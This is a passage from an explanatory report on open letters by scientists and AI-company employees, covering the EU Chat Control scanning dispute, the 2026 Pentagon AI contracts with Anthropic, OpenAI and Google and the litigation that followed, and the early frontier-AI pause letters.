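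The search for known images uses a perceptual hash, a short digital fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone shrinks or recompresses a picture. Software compares each picture's fingerprint with those of images that investigators have confirmed as abuse. This method cannot find new images, so the Commission also wanted AI classifiers to estimate from a picture's content whether it shows abuse, and others to check written conversations for signs of grooming.

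End-to-end encryption complicates this because only the sender's and recipient's phones can decrypt a message on services such as Signal and WhatsApp, so the company can't search messages on its servers. The proposal left one obvious way around this, client-side scanning, in which the app on the sender's phone checks a photograph before encrypting it. If the software finds a match, or the classifier's score is high enough, the app sends a report outside the encrypted conversation.

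Client-side scanning leaves the encryption intact, so supporters can say that nobody has broken it. Security researchers argued in a 2021 paper that such scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net, 2026). The list of fingerprints the software looks for has to stay secret, so a government could add pictures unrelated to child abuse without users being able to check. Apple announced a similar scheme for photographs in August 2021, postponed it a month later after protests, and dropped it in 2022.

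### How many false alarms?

In May 2024, the scientists published an example calculation of the false alarms that message scanning could produce. WhatsApp users send about 140 billion messages a day. If software checks one in a hundred and flags one in a thousand of the harmless ones it checks, it will produce about 1.4 million false alarms a day.

That is a worldwide figure. If a tenth of the messages involve someone in the EU, reviewers would face 140,000 false alarms a day. At one a minute, about 290 people could clear them in an eight-hour shift, which a company like Meta could easily afford. Privacy is a bigger concern than staffing, because strangers would look at some 51 million innocent messages a year. Real cases would also be hard to find among the false alarms because, as with Total Information Awareness, they are so rare. If one checked message in a million contained abuse material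 and the software caught 90 per cent of it, about one alarm in 1,100 would be correct.

Belgium, which led the negotiations between governments in early 2024, suggested reporting users for suspected new material only after repeated hits. Innocent users could still be reported. At the same error rate of 0.1 per cent, someone who sends ten photographs a day would set off about 3.65 false alarms a year, with an 88 per cent chance of at least two. A parent who shares beach pictures would probably face a higher risk of repeated false alarms, because similar photographs tend to cause the same mistake.

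For known images, the Commission cited an estimate of one false match in 50 billion for the most widely used fingerprinting software. At 1.4 billion checks a day, that is one false alarm every five weeks. Even if the true rate were one in a million, there would be 1,400 false alarms a day instead of 1.4 million. The false-alarm argument is therefore strong against classifiers but much weaker against fingerprinting, so the scientists had to change their emphasis whenever governments changed what they wanted to detect.

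### The letters and the drafts

More than 300 researchers sent the first letter to EU lawmakers on 4 July 2023, according to *Open letter* by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. In a Euronews article the same day, scientists wrote that the proposal had "deep technical flaws that cannot be solved".

| Letter | What was on the table | The scientists' main reply | Signers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
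| July 2023 | The Commission's full plan | No existing technology can do this safely or accurately | Over 300, later 465 |
| May 2024 | Belgian draft aimed at riskier services, with reports after repeated hits | Millions of false alarms would remain | Roughly 300 |
| September 2025 | Danish draft covering images and web links, but not text or audio | Scanning on the device undermines encryption however engineers build it | About 400, then 502 within days |
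| December 2026 | Permanent voluntary scanning | Search only suspects whom a judicial authority has identified | 594 on 1 December, over 650 a day later |

Researchers wrote another letter about an August 2024 draft that Hungary produced when it took over the negotiations. That draft limited compulsory detection to known images. According to CEPIS's *Open Letter Calls on Academics to Oppose EU’s Proposed Child Sexual Abuse*, the signers acknowledged some concessions but still considered the plan disproportionate and ineffective.

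Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal* reported that the Danish draft of 24 July 2025 dropped the scanning of text and audio. The researchers could therefore no longer concentrate on grooming classifiers. *‘Danger to Democracy’* (Breyer, 2025) quotes their reply that on-device detection "inherently undermines" end-to-end encryption "regardless of its technical implementation". They also repeated that no algorithm could find unknown abuse images without making many errors. CROSSING, a Darmstadt research centre whose members signed the letter, credited the draft in *Chat Control* (2025) with better reporting rules but criticised it for weakening earlier safeguards.

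The totals depend heavily on the day of the count. heise online's *400 scientists speak out against chat control* reported about 400 signers in September 2025, and CyberInsider gave 502 soon afterwards. The 2023 letter reached 465 over several weeks, according to epicenter.works' *Is this the most criticised draft EU law of all time?*. Alvy (2026), in *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros*, put the latest letter above 650 on its second day, about 40 per cent more than the 2023 letter, after a dip in between. The organisers accept only people with a relevant doctorate or an equivalent distinction. The increase is therefore noticeable but isn't a mass movement, and the numbers are better evidence that specialists have not changed their minds.

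### The votes in the Council

Ministers from the member states meet in the Council, which must agree on a law with the directly elected European Parliament. Four or more governments can block a proposal in the Council if they represent more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. Germany has nearly a fifth.

The Council postponed a decision in September 2023. By May 2024 France and Poland, both former opponents, had become more favourable to the Belgian draft, according to heise online's *Petition*. Belgium still cancelled a vote that June because it lacked a majority, and Hungary's attempt that autumn also failed. Denmark planned a vote for 14 October 2025 but dropped it after Germany opposed the plan, and on 30 October it gave up compulsory detection, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) reported. On 26 November the Council adopted a position. It contained no duty to scan, but critics quoted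 in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) feared that it would still pressure companies to scan voluntarily.

Parliament's position in November 2023 left encrypted messages out and allowed orders only against suspects. This matched the scientists' arguments, but members had other advice that supported the same conclusion. The Council's own lawyers had warned in April 2023, ten weeks before the first letter, that general scanning might violate the core of the right to privacy. In the same month, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) drafted an assessment for members of whether the plan's measures were necessary and proportionate.

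The Netherlands declined to support the Hungarian draft in October 2024, citing a warning from the Dutch intelligence service that scanning encrypted messages would endanger digital security. The scientists had made this argument for over a year, but the minister could rely on his own government's agency. In Germany the decisive statements were about civil liberties. Spahn, by then the governing conservatives' leader in parliament, compared the plan to opening everyone's letters as a precaution and did not mention error rates. The messaging service Signal had threatened to leave Europe, and citizens had sent politicians a large number of emails. Technology companies and an association representing more than 45,000 small digital firms also objected in an *Open letter to EU Member States on the proposed CSA Regulation*.

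The letters probably mattered most because these other opponents could use them. Campaigners cited the 2023 letter alongside the Council lawyers' opinion in their *Statement to EU countries* (2023), which let them present the plan as both illegal and unworkable. Examples of governments changing their votes because of a letter are much harder to find.

### The case for detection

Child-protection groups point to the harm done by abuse images, which can circulate for years after the abuse. A fingerprint match with a known image can lead police to an offender and sometimes to a child still in danger. The IWF, a British charity that finds such images and works to remove them, argues that fingerprint matching is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy. It welcomed Denmark's effort to keep voluntary detection legal but said that voluntary detection alone could not deal with the scale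 of the problem. A company that scans voluntarily can also stop at any time, or encrypt its service so that it can no longer scan messages.

ECLAG (2025), a coalition of child-rights organisations, rejects the charge of mass surveillance. It points out that under the original plan, companies would first have had to assess their risks and try other measures, and detection would have needed a court order. These requirements would have guarded against a rogue official or company. But the court would have approved searching a service rather than a suspect, so innocent users would still have had their messages checked.

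Police chiefs from 32 European countries warned in April 2024 that as companies adopted end-to-end encryption, they would stop seeing abuse on their own platforms, and police would lose the reports and the evidence. This is hard to dispute. The scientists counter that offenders would adapt faster than everyone else. They could alter a picture until its fingerprint changed, encrypt a file before sending it, or move to an app that ignored European law. Scanning would still catch careless offenders, and police do catch many of those, so evasion reduces the benefit of scanning without removing it.

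Opponents also doubt that police could use more reports. According to epicenter.works, FBI officials told visiting members of the European Parliament in May 2023 that the bureau already had to prioritise among the cases it received, though that is also an argument for hiring more investigators. German police found that nearly half of the reports they received in 2024 through the American clearing house for such material did not concern a crime under German law. Some of those reports may have correctly flagged images that are illegal elsewhere, so the figure is not an error rate for the software.

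Supporters of detection have also written letters. In February 2026, IWF and 108 other organisations called for a strong regulation, according to IWF (2026). When the temporary law that permitted voluntary scanning was about to lapse that spring, more than 245 organisations signed ECLAG's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA* in protest. Politicians could find expert or charitable backing on either side, but the scientists faced no comparable opposition on whether the classifiers were accurate enough.

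### The law in December 2026

The temporary law lapsed on 3 April 2026. In March, Parliament had rejected by a single vote the automated assessment of previously unknown material, according to Patrick Breyer, a former member whom Tsai quotes. Companies had no clear legal basis for scanning until the Council approved a replacement on 23 July, as Executive Digest's *UE prolonga até 2028 regras para deteção de abuso sexual infantil online* (2026) reported. The new rules last until 3 April 2028 and expressly exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo scan voluntarily, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026).

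The permanent law remains unsettled. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, described the dispute in June as one between allowing companies to scan all users if they choose and requiring them to scan suspects. Talks on 29 September failed to resolve it, according to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. Parliament wants each search to be approved in advance and limited to known material. According to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, reported by anoni.net, at least nine governments wanted voluntary scanning to cover new images and grooming as well. Spain's representative mentioned more than 1,000 abuse videos that campaigners had found on TikTok. Those videos show a serious failure of moderation, but TikTok can search its own servers without putting a scanner on anyone's phone.

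The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. Ireland, which now leads the talks for the governments, has since proposed that the rules on voluntary scanning no longer explicitly protect these messages, according to a document that leaked on 1 December. The German Bar Association warned that this could open the way to client-side scanning. Reuter also reports that campaigners wrote to the German justice minister to remind her that the government promised in 2025 to oppose scanning without suspicion. The IWF, by contrast, urged Ireland to finish the law "without delay", according to O'Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*.

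There may be no agreement on 8 December. Lithuania takes over from Ireland in January and has reportedly said it will not put much effort into the subject, according to Alexandersson's *Chat Control* (2026), on a Swedish campaign site. Without an agreement, the temporary rules would continue.

### Why the scientists kept writing

By answering each draft, the researchers could explain which of their objections remained. A single letter in 2023 would soon have been out of date. Its signers objected to a plan to detect grooming and new images, and Hungary's draft made detecting either one optional. Hungary could then have told wavering governments that it had dealt with the scientists' complaints, and Denmark could have said something similar after removing text and audio. The researchers usually responded shortly before governments had to decide. The September 2025 letter, for example, came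 out three days before a meeting of national officials and five weeks before the planned vote.

Other groups used the same method, such as the Global Encryption Coalition, whose leading members include Mozilla and the Internet Society. *GEC Steering Committee Statement on 1 July Text* (2025) recounts how the coalition commented on the Belgian, Hungarian and Danish drafts in turn. Their involvement makes it harder to single out the scientists' contribution, though the coalition relied on experts' security arguments.

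The scientists also moved from opposing a plan to supporting a rival one. In the December 2026 letter, they endorsed Parliament's position that companies should analyse private messages only for suspects identified by a judicial authority, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). Parliament's negotiators can therefore cite them in favour of a specific text. The contact-tracing researchers could offer an alternative from the start in 2020, which may be one reason they needed only one statement.

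The persuasion did not last, however. Denmark revived compulsory detection of new images a year after Hungary had dropped it, and many governments still want classifiers to look for grooming. The letters' most plausible achievement is helping to delay compulsory scanning, which is still not law more than four and a half years after the Commission proposed it. Politicians with wider aims have also found the letters useful. On 2 December 2026, Austria's far-right Freedom Party announced that the latest letter confirmed its long-standing criticism of Brussels (FPÖ, 2026). Signers who want to keep the trust of pro-European governments may not welcome that endorsement.

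Some of the technical dispute may soon be easier to settle. From 1 February 2027, companies that scan voluntarily must publish how many hits they get and how many are false, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026). Until now, the scientists have had to assume an error rate, and their opponents have had to rely largely on estimates from people who develop or sell the software.

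## Employee letters on the Pentagon's use of AI in 2026

In early 2026, employees of American AI companies wrote to their managers about the military, as Google's staff had done over Project Maven eight years earlier. Maven's software only looked for objects in drone video, but the large language models of 2026 can summarise intelligence, search records and write code, so a company that supplies one can't know what the armed forces will do with it. Staff at Google and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wanted their companies to rule out two uses. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon and tightened it within days, and Google signed a looser one two months later.

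### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute began with a third company, Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept the wording.

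The mistrust grew after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The press reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about how its technology was used. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

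On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the new term. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that could expose the military to spying or sabotage. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials had previously applied that label only to foreign companies. Amodei refused on 26 February. Hegseth ordered the designation the next day, and Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company and gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

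### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Staff at Google and OpenAI published their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", before Anthropic's deadline passed. The Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI for the permission that Anthropic had refused. The signers wrote that it was trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in", and that this strategy could work only if nobody knew where the others stood.

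Suppose Google and OpenAI would each prefer to refuse the Pentagon's terms, provided the other refuses too. If Google expects OpenAI to sign, it would lose a contract by refusing and the Pentagon would get its AI anyway, so Google signs. OpenAI reasons the same way about Google, and both accept terms that neither wanted. They could avoid this if each had good reason to trust the other to refuse. The employees who signed the letter hoped to supply some of that trust, and described their purpose as "shared understanding and solidarity" (quoted in Reece 2026).

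The signers asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance inside the United States or for killing people without human oversight. The organisers said they belonged to no AI company or political group. They checked that each signer worked at one of the two companies but let signers withhold their names from the public.

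The letter had just over 200 signatures on the evening of 26 February, more than 160 of them from Google, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported over 450, with about half of the signers giving their names. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported that the total approached 900 by 10 March and later came close to 1,000. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had nearly 200,000 employees, so the signers from Google were well under 1 per cent of its staff, though most of its other employees did not build AI models.

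The signers could show where employees stood, but they couldn't commit their companies to refusing, because only executives could do that. The alliance was also incomplete from the start, because Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed earlier that week to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. The Pentagon would have had one advanced model to use even if Google and OpenAI had both refused.

Some Google employees tried a more targeted approach. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, expected the company to ignore the resignations of a hundred ordinary engineers but listen to a few people it could hardly replace, above all its chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) writes that he gathered about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to Dean within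 a day or two. He also wrote a 25-page proposal that included contract wording and plans for a review body led by Dean. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, referred the proposal to senior policy staff, but Turner never received an assessment.

Turner also sought help from scientists outside the companies. At a conference in Paris on 25 February, Stuart Russell, a prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket". His association for safe and ethical AI promised to poll its members on a statement but, according to Turner, never held the poll or issued the statement. One reason he heard was that Anthropic had already said it would not give way, but that left out Google, which did not sign for another two months.

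### OpenAI signs, then renegotiates

On Friday 27 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company would insist on the same limits as Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract also let the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes", the permission Anthropic had rejected.

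The main weakness of OpenAI's original contract concerned data that the government buys. Data brokers sell records of people's movements, web browsing and finances, often collected by phone apps. American agencies buy these records without a warrant, and AI can combine scattered records into a detailed account of someone's life. The contract restricted the "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", wording that could have excluded purchased data.

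Employees questioned the deal in public, and enough customers switched to Claude to make it the most popular app in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned. Altman went back to Michael to rework the contract, and on Monday 2 March he told staff that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". That day OpenAI published new clauses that both sides had agreed to but not yet formally signed, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

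The February letter probably had little direct effect on these changes. OpenAI made its deal a day after the letter came out, and the signers had asked it to refuse the Pentagon's demands, not to negotiate better wording. The criticism over the following weekend is a more convincing cause because the new clauses dealt with the flaw that critics had found. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown agreed in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* that the original wording had left open "novel ways that AI could potentially enable legal surveillance". It is harder to separate the influence of staff from that of customers. Altman addressed his apology to employees first, which suggests that he was worried about them, but OpenAI also sells subscriptions to the public and had to stop people from cancelling.

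The Pentagon had its own reasons to agree. It had just dropped one of its main AI suppliers and needed a replacement, and officials wanted to show that they did not plan to spy on Americans. One official told Axios that the new wording proved the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

### Google signs in April

On 27 April, more than 600 Google employees sent a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, according to L'Orient Today's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*. Quartz (2026) reported that they wanted Google to refuse all classified work with the Pentagon. This demand was much broader than the one in the February letter, which covered only two uses.

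The employees objected to all classified work because Google would be unable to see how anyone used its Gemini models on classified networks, which the military keeps separate from the internet. "Trust us" would be the only safeguard, as they put it in The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Their broad objection made sense, since a ban on two uses means little if the supplier can't find out about violations.

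The letter came too late to stop Google from reaching an agreement. Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work* reported that news of the deal broke at the same time. The number of signers later rose to around 1,000, a quarter of the 2018 total. Google replied in a staff memo that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to.

### What the contracts require

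The table compares the wording that OpenAI published with the terms of Google's contract as Nolan and Turner describe them.

| | OpenAI, 27 February | OpenAI, 2 March | Google, April |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General permission | All lawful purposes | Unchanged | Any lawful purpose |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance |
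| Autonomous weapons | None where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Unchanged | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Allowed, within existing law | Excluded without a new agreement | No exclusion reported |
| Safety filters | OpenAI controls them | Unchanged | Google must adjust them if the government asks |

Lawyers read "should not" as a statement of what Google hopes for, which the Pentagon can ignore without breaking the contract. Google also has to remove any of Gemini's built-in safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to have won a real guarantee against some kinds of mass surveillance and that Google had not. He cautioned that less of OpenAI's contract was public, so other parts of it could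 undo the guarantee.

OpenAI's guarantee also has loopholes. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) focuses on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". American special forces once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 per cent of them were Americans, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans. An officer who wanted the data to track foreigners could say that any surveillance of Americans was not deliberate, and the contract might permit it.

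The word "surveillance" poses a second difficulty. The government has long maintained that it covers only collecting data, not searching data the government already holds. Under that reading, an analyst could ask an OpenAI model to build profiles of Americans from records the Pentagon had already bought. OpenAI could answer that the new clause mentions the "use" of purchased information as well as its purchase. Laperruque found that encouraging but could not tell which reading would prevail. He called the exclusion of the intelligence agencies meaningful, though he wondered whether those agencies could ask another part of the Pentagon to run a search for them.

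The clause on weapons adds less, because it prohibits OpenAI's models from independently directing a weapon only where another rule already requires human control. OpenAI says the contract fixes those rules as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon can't loosen them later. The company relies more on running the models on its own cloud service instead of on board a drone, where it thinks a fully autonomous weapon would need them. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow for a drone anyway. But a model in a distant data centre could still pick targets and send them to a weapon by radio, so keeping the models in the cloud is an incomplete safeguard.

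OpenAI has one advantage that Google's critics wanted. It uses its own software to monitor the Pentagon's use, involves engineers with security clearances, and says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. It is unclear whether OpenAI would do so, given what had just happened to Anthropic.

### Why Google's staff had less influence than in 2018

Former and current employees told Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, that job cuts had weakened them. Nolan said companies wanted to move money into AI, which they thought might replace engineers. She added that Google had closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, which made organising harder. Some staff hadn't heard of the letter.

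These explanations fit Google as a whole better than they fit DeepMind, where many of the signers worked. Steinhorn (2026) writes in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years because it worries about losing researchers. Its staff could also still reach each other. Turner posted a message in an internal discussion channel that drew more than 125 hearts, and he privately asked the people who had left them to sign his petition. The closed forums probably kept the protest small outside DeepMind, but they do not explain why management disregarded the people it most wanted to keep.

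Managers could also point out that rivals had signed. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). But Google also had eager competitors in 2018 and still gave up Maven. The number of suppliers mattered more to the Pentagon, which could be generous to OpenAI in early March but had little need to make concessions to Google by late April.

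The biggest change was how much money a company could lose by refusing. In 2018 Google risked a contract worth $15 million to it. By 2026 it had seen Anthropic lose its Pentagon work and warn a court that other customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Turner told Google's lawyers that if the company didn't oppose the threat against Anthropic, the government could use it against Google in every later negotiation.

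Still, Google may not have needed a threat, because it was already heading towards a deal. It had dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance a year before the ultimatum. It had also won part of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and made Gemini available to three million Pentagon personnel. The threat did make it riskier for Google to change course. Throughout March, senior managers had assured Turner that Google would never accept "all lawful use", which may have persuaded some employees that they didn't need to protest.

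The employees did have some effect on the Pentagon. In March the *New York Times* reported, in a passage that Turner reprints, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because of the Maven protest. A court brief that Dean and other researchers had signed in support of Anthropic added to the officials' worries that Google might back out again. Those worries may have slowed the negotiations, though nobody has shown by how much. They also gave Google's managers a commercial reason to prove that their staff could no longer overrule them.

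OpenAI's employees faced the same government threat and the same competitors as Google's, but they won some concessions. Customers supported them, and they acted when the Pentagon had few alternatives. OpenAI could also satisfy many of its employees by changing a few sentences, while Google could have met its employees' demand only by giving up the entire contract.

### Who should set the limits

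The Pentagon's main argument was about democracy. The administration accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but have no say over who runs an AI company. Altman similarly said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they disliked the people in power.

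There was also a practical argument for the Pentagon's position. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and so decides what Claude will refuse to do. A commander who depends on the model could discover mid-operation that the company and the Pentagon disagree about acceptable use. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, defends the Pentagon on this ground, arguing that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

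Both are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but much weaker reasons to punish one that states its conditions openly before it signs. The democratic argument also assumes that elected representatives have set the rules. Where courts have not ruled, "any lawful use" means whatever the government's own lawyers consider lawful. For example, no court has ruled on whether the military may buy Americans' location data without a warrant, and the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning, despite years of questions from members of Congress.

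The critics did not generally want companies to make the final decision either. Laperruque thought public debate should settle these questions, not private contracts, and Brown said the world should not have to trust AI laboratories or intelligence agencies for its safety. They disagreed with the Pentagon about who should set the limits until there is a law.

It is also odd that the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that it had called intolerable from Anthropic. It may have trusted OpenAI more, since one official accused Anthropic of "personal vendettas". Or it may have agreed because OpenAI's limits mostly repeat existing law and let the Pentagon interpret them.

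### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March, in California and in Washington. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google filed an amicus brief, which lets outsiders advise a court, in support of Anthropic. They argued that punishing a leading American company would damage the country's competitiveness in AI. They signed in a personal capacity, but Dean's name drew attention because Google had stayed silent. The employees also filed in the Washington case on 13 March and 22 April, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

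There were two cases because the Pentagon had used two laws. The California court considered a designation under an older procurement statute that defines supply-chain risk narrowly. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that a judge there blocked the government in late March while the case went on. The court set the designation aside on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington considered a second designation, under a broader law from 2018. It refused to suspend that designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one.

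The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the buyer needs. The majority saw no need for a bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic answered that it had no remote switch to turn Claude off, but the judges considered its control over each new version enough. They also rejected its claim that the Pentagon had punished it for its views on AI safety, finding that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as meaning deception, because the same sentence of the law mentions sabotage and malicious functions, and not the "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked.

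The judges were arguing about the meaning of a statute, on which AI researchers have no special authority. That may be one reason the employees' brief did not persuade the majority, although separate briefs from former service secretaries and 149 former judges did not persuade it either.

The ruling affects future letters more than it affected this one. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called the decision troubling because it left contractors less certain of what they could safely refuse. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief for Anthropic, but its worry is reasonable because an executive who gives employees the limits they ask for could now put the company's other business at risk.

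Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November. The label remains in force, and there is no sign that the Pentagon has given up its "any lawful use" rule.

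### From letters to a union

After Google signed, some opponents left. Turner resigned, and a Google director followed in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Dean had left by early August but has not publicly connected his departure with the Pentagon. In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, resigned over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. She told Biddle that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the BBC found several others who had resigned or were preparing to.

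None of these departures changed the contract, but Liguori's may lead DeepMind to change its employment terms. She published the terms, which forbade researchers to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind now intends to amend that clause, including for people who have already signed it. That would make future letters a little less risky to sign.

Those who stayed turned to unions. On 12 November two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles union recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support at DeepMind for a ballot, whose result would legally bind the company. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000, and Steinhorn at 1,200. Earlier talks about voluntary recognition had failed. A union official said that managers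 had treated them as a "box-ticking exercise", while DeepMind said it had listened to both supporters and opponents and acted in good faith.

The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, such as technology that would let a military automate killing. This right would last longer than the pressure from a letter, which managers can ignore until the anger passes. But it would be less ambitious than what Google's staff asked for in April. If an engineer declined military work, the company could still give it to a colleague, and general improvements to Gemini would still help every customer, including the Pentagon.

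DeepMind argues that a union could bargain only over matters like hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts the company takes. If so, winning the ballot will not by itself give staff a say over military work. Staff could still threaten a strike, which Liguori thinks companies could not withstand because models such as Gemini need constant maintenance. In 2020, Belfield made the same argument about AI services. That argument may not be true for much longer, since the organisers want to unionise before companies can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable.

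One of them doubted that American colleagues would organise over military contracts, because they worry more about AI's danger to humanity as a whole. Another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, deals more closely with that danger.

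## Letters on frontier AI, from the 2023 pause call to "Pacing the Frontier"

Most signers of the earlier letters wanted something canceled, such as a contract, a purchase or one component of a program. Letters about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, rarely have such a target. Several companies build these models for their own customers, so no official can end the work by cutting a budget, and if one company stops alone, its rivals can continue. The signers mostly ask governments to write new rules or build new tools. Many signers also develop the technology they are warning about and intend to continue.

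It is harder to tell whether such a letter worked. Whether Google renewed its Maven contract is easy to check, but a government that holds a summit after experts raise an alarm may already have been planning one. The most useful evidence is an official citing the letter when explaining a decision.

### The pause that did not happen

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published the first of these letters in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers asked all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk were among the first to sign, and the number of signers later passed 30,000.

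The signers wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, but outsiders could not see what a company was training, and experts had not agreed on how to judge whether a partly trained model was more powerful than GPT-4. No laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman told senators in May that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he had criticised the letter in April for lacking technical detail. Musk set up xAI in the same month that he signed the letter.

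At the end of May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, signed it with Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not commit anyone to a specific action, so the company heads could sign it without changing their plans.

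### Whom the 2023 letters reached

In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act responded to the pause letter with a letter of their own. They disagreed with its more alarmist claims but shared its main message, and they asked President Joe Biden and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to call a summit on powerful AI. These members were already writing rules for general-purpose models, so the pause letter prompted them to speak more than it changed their aims.

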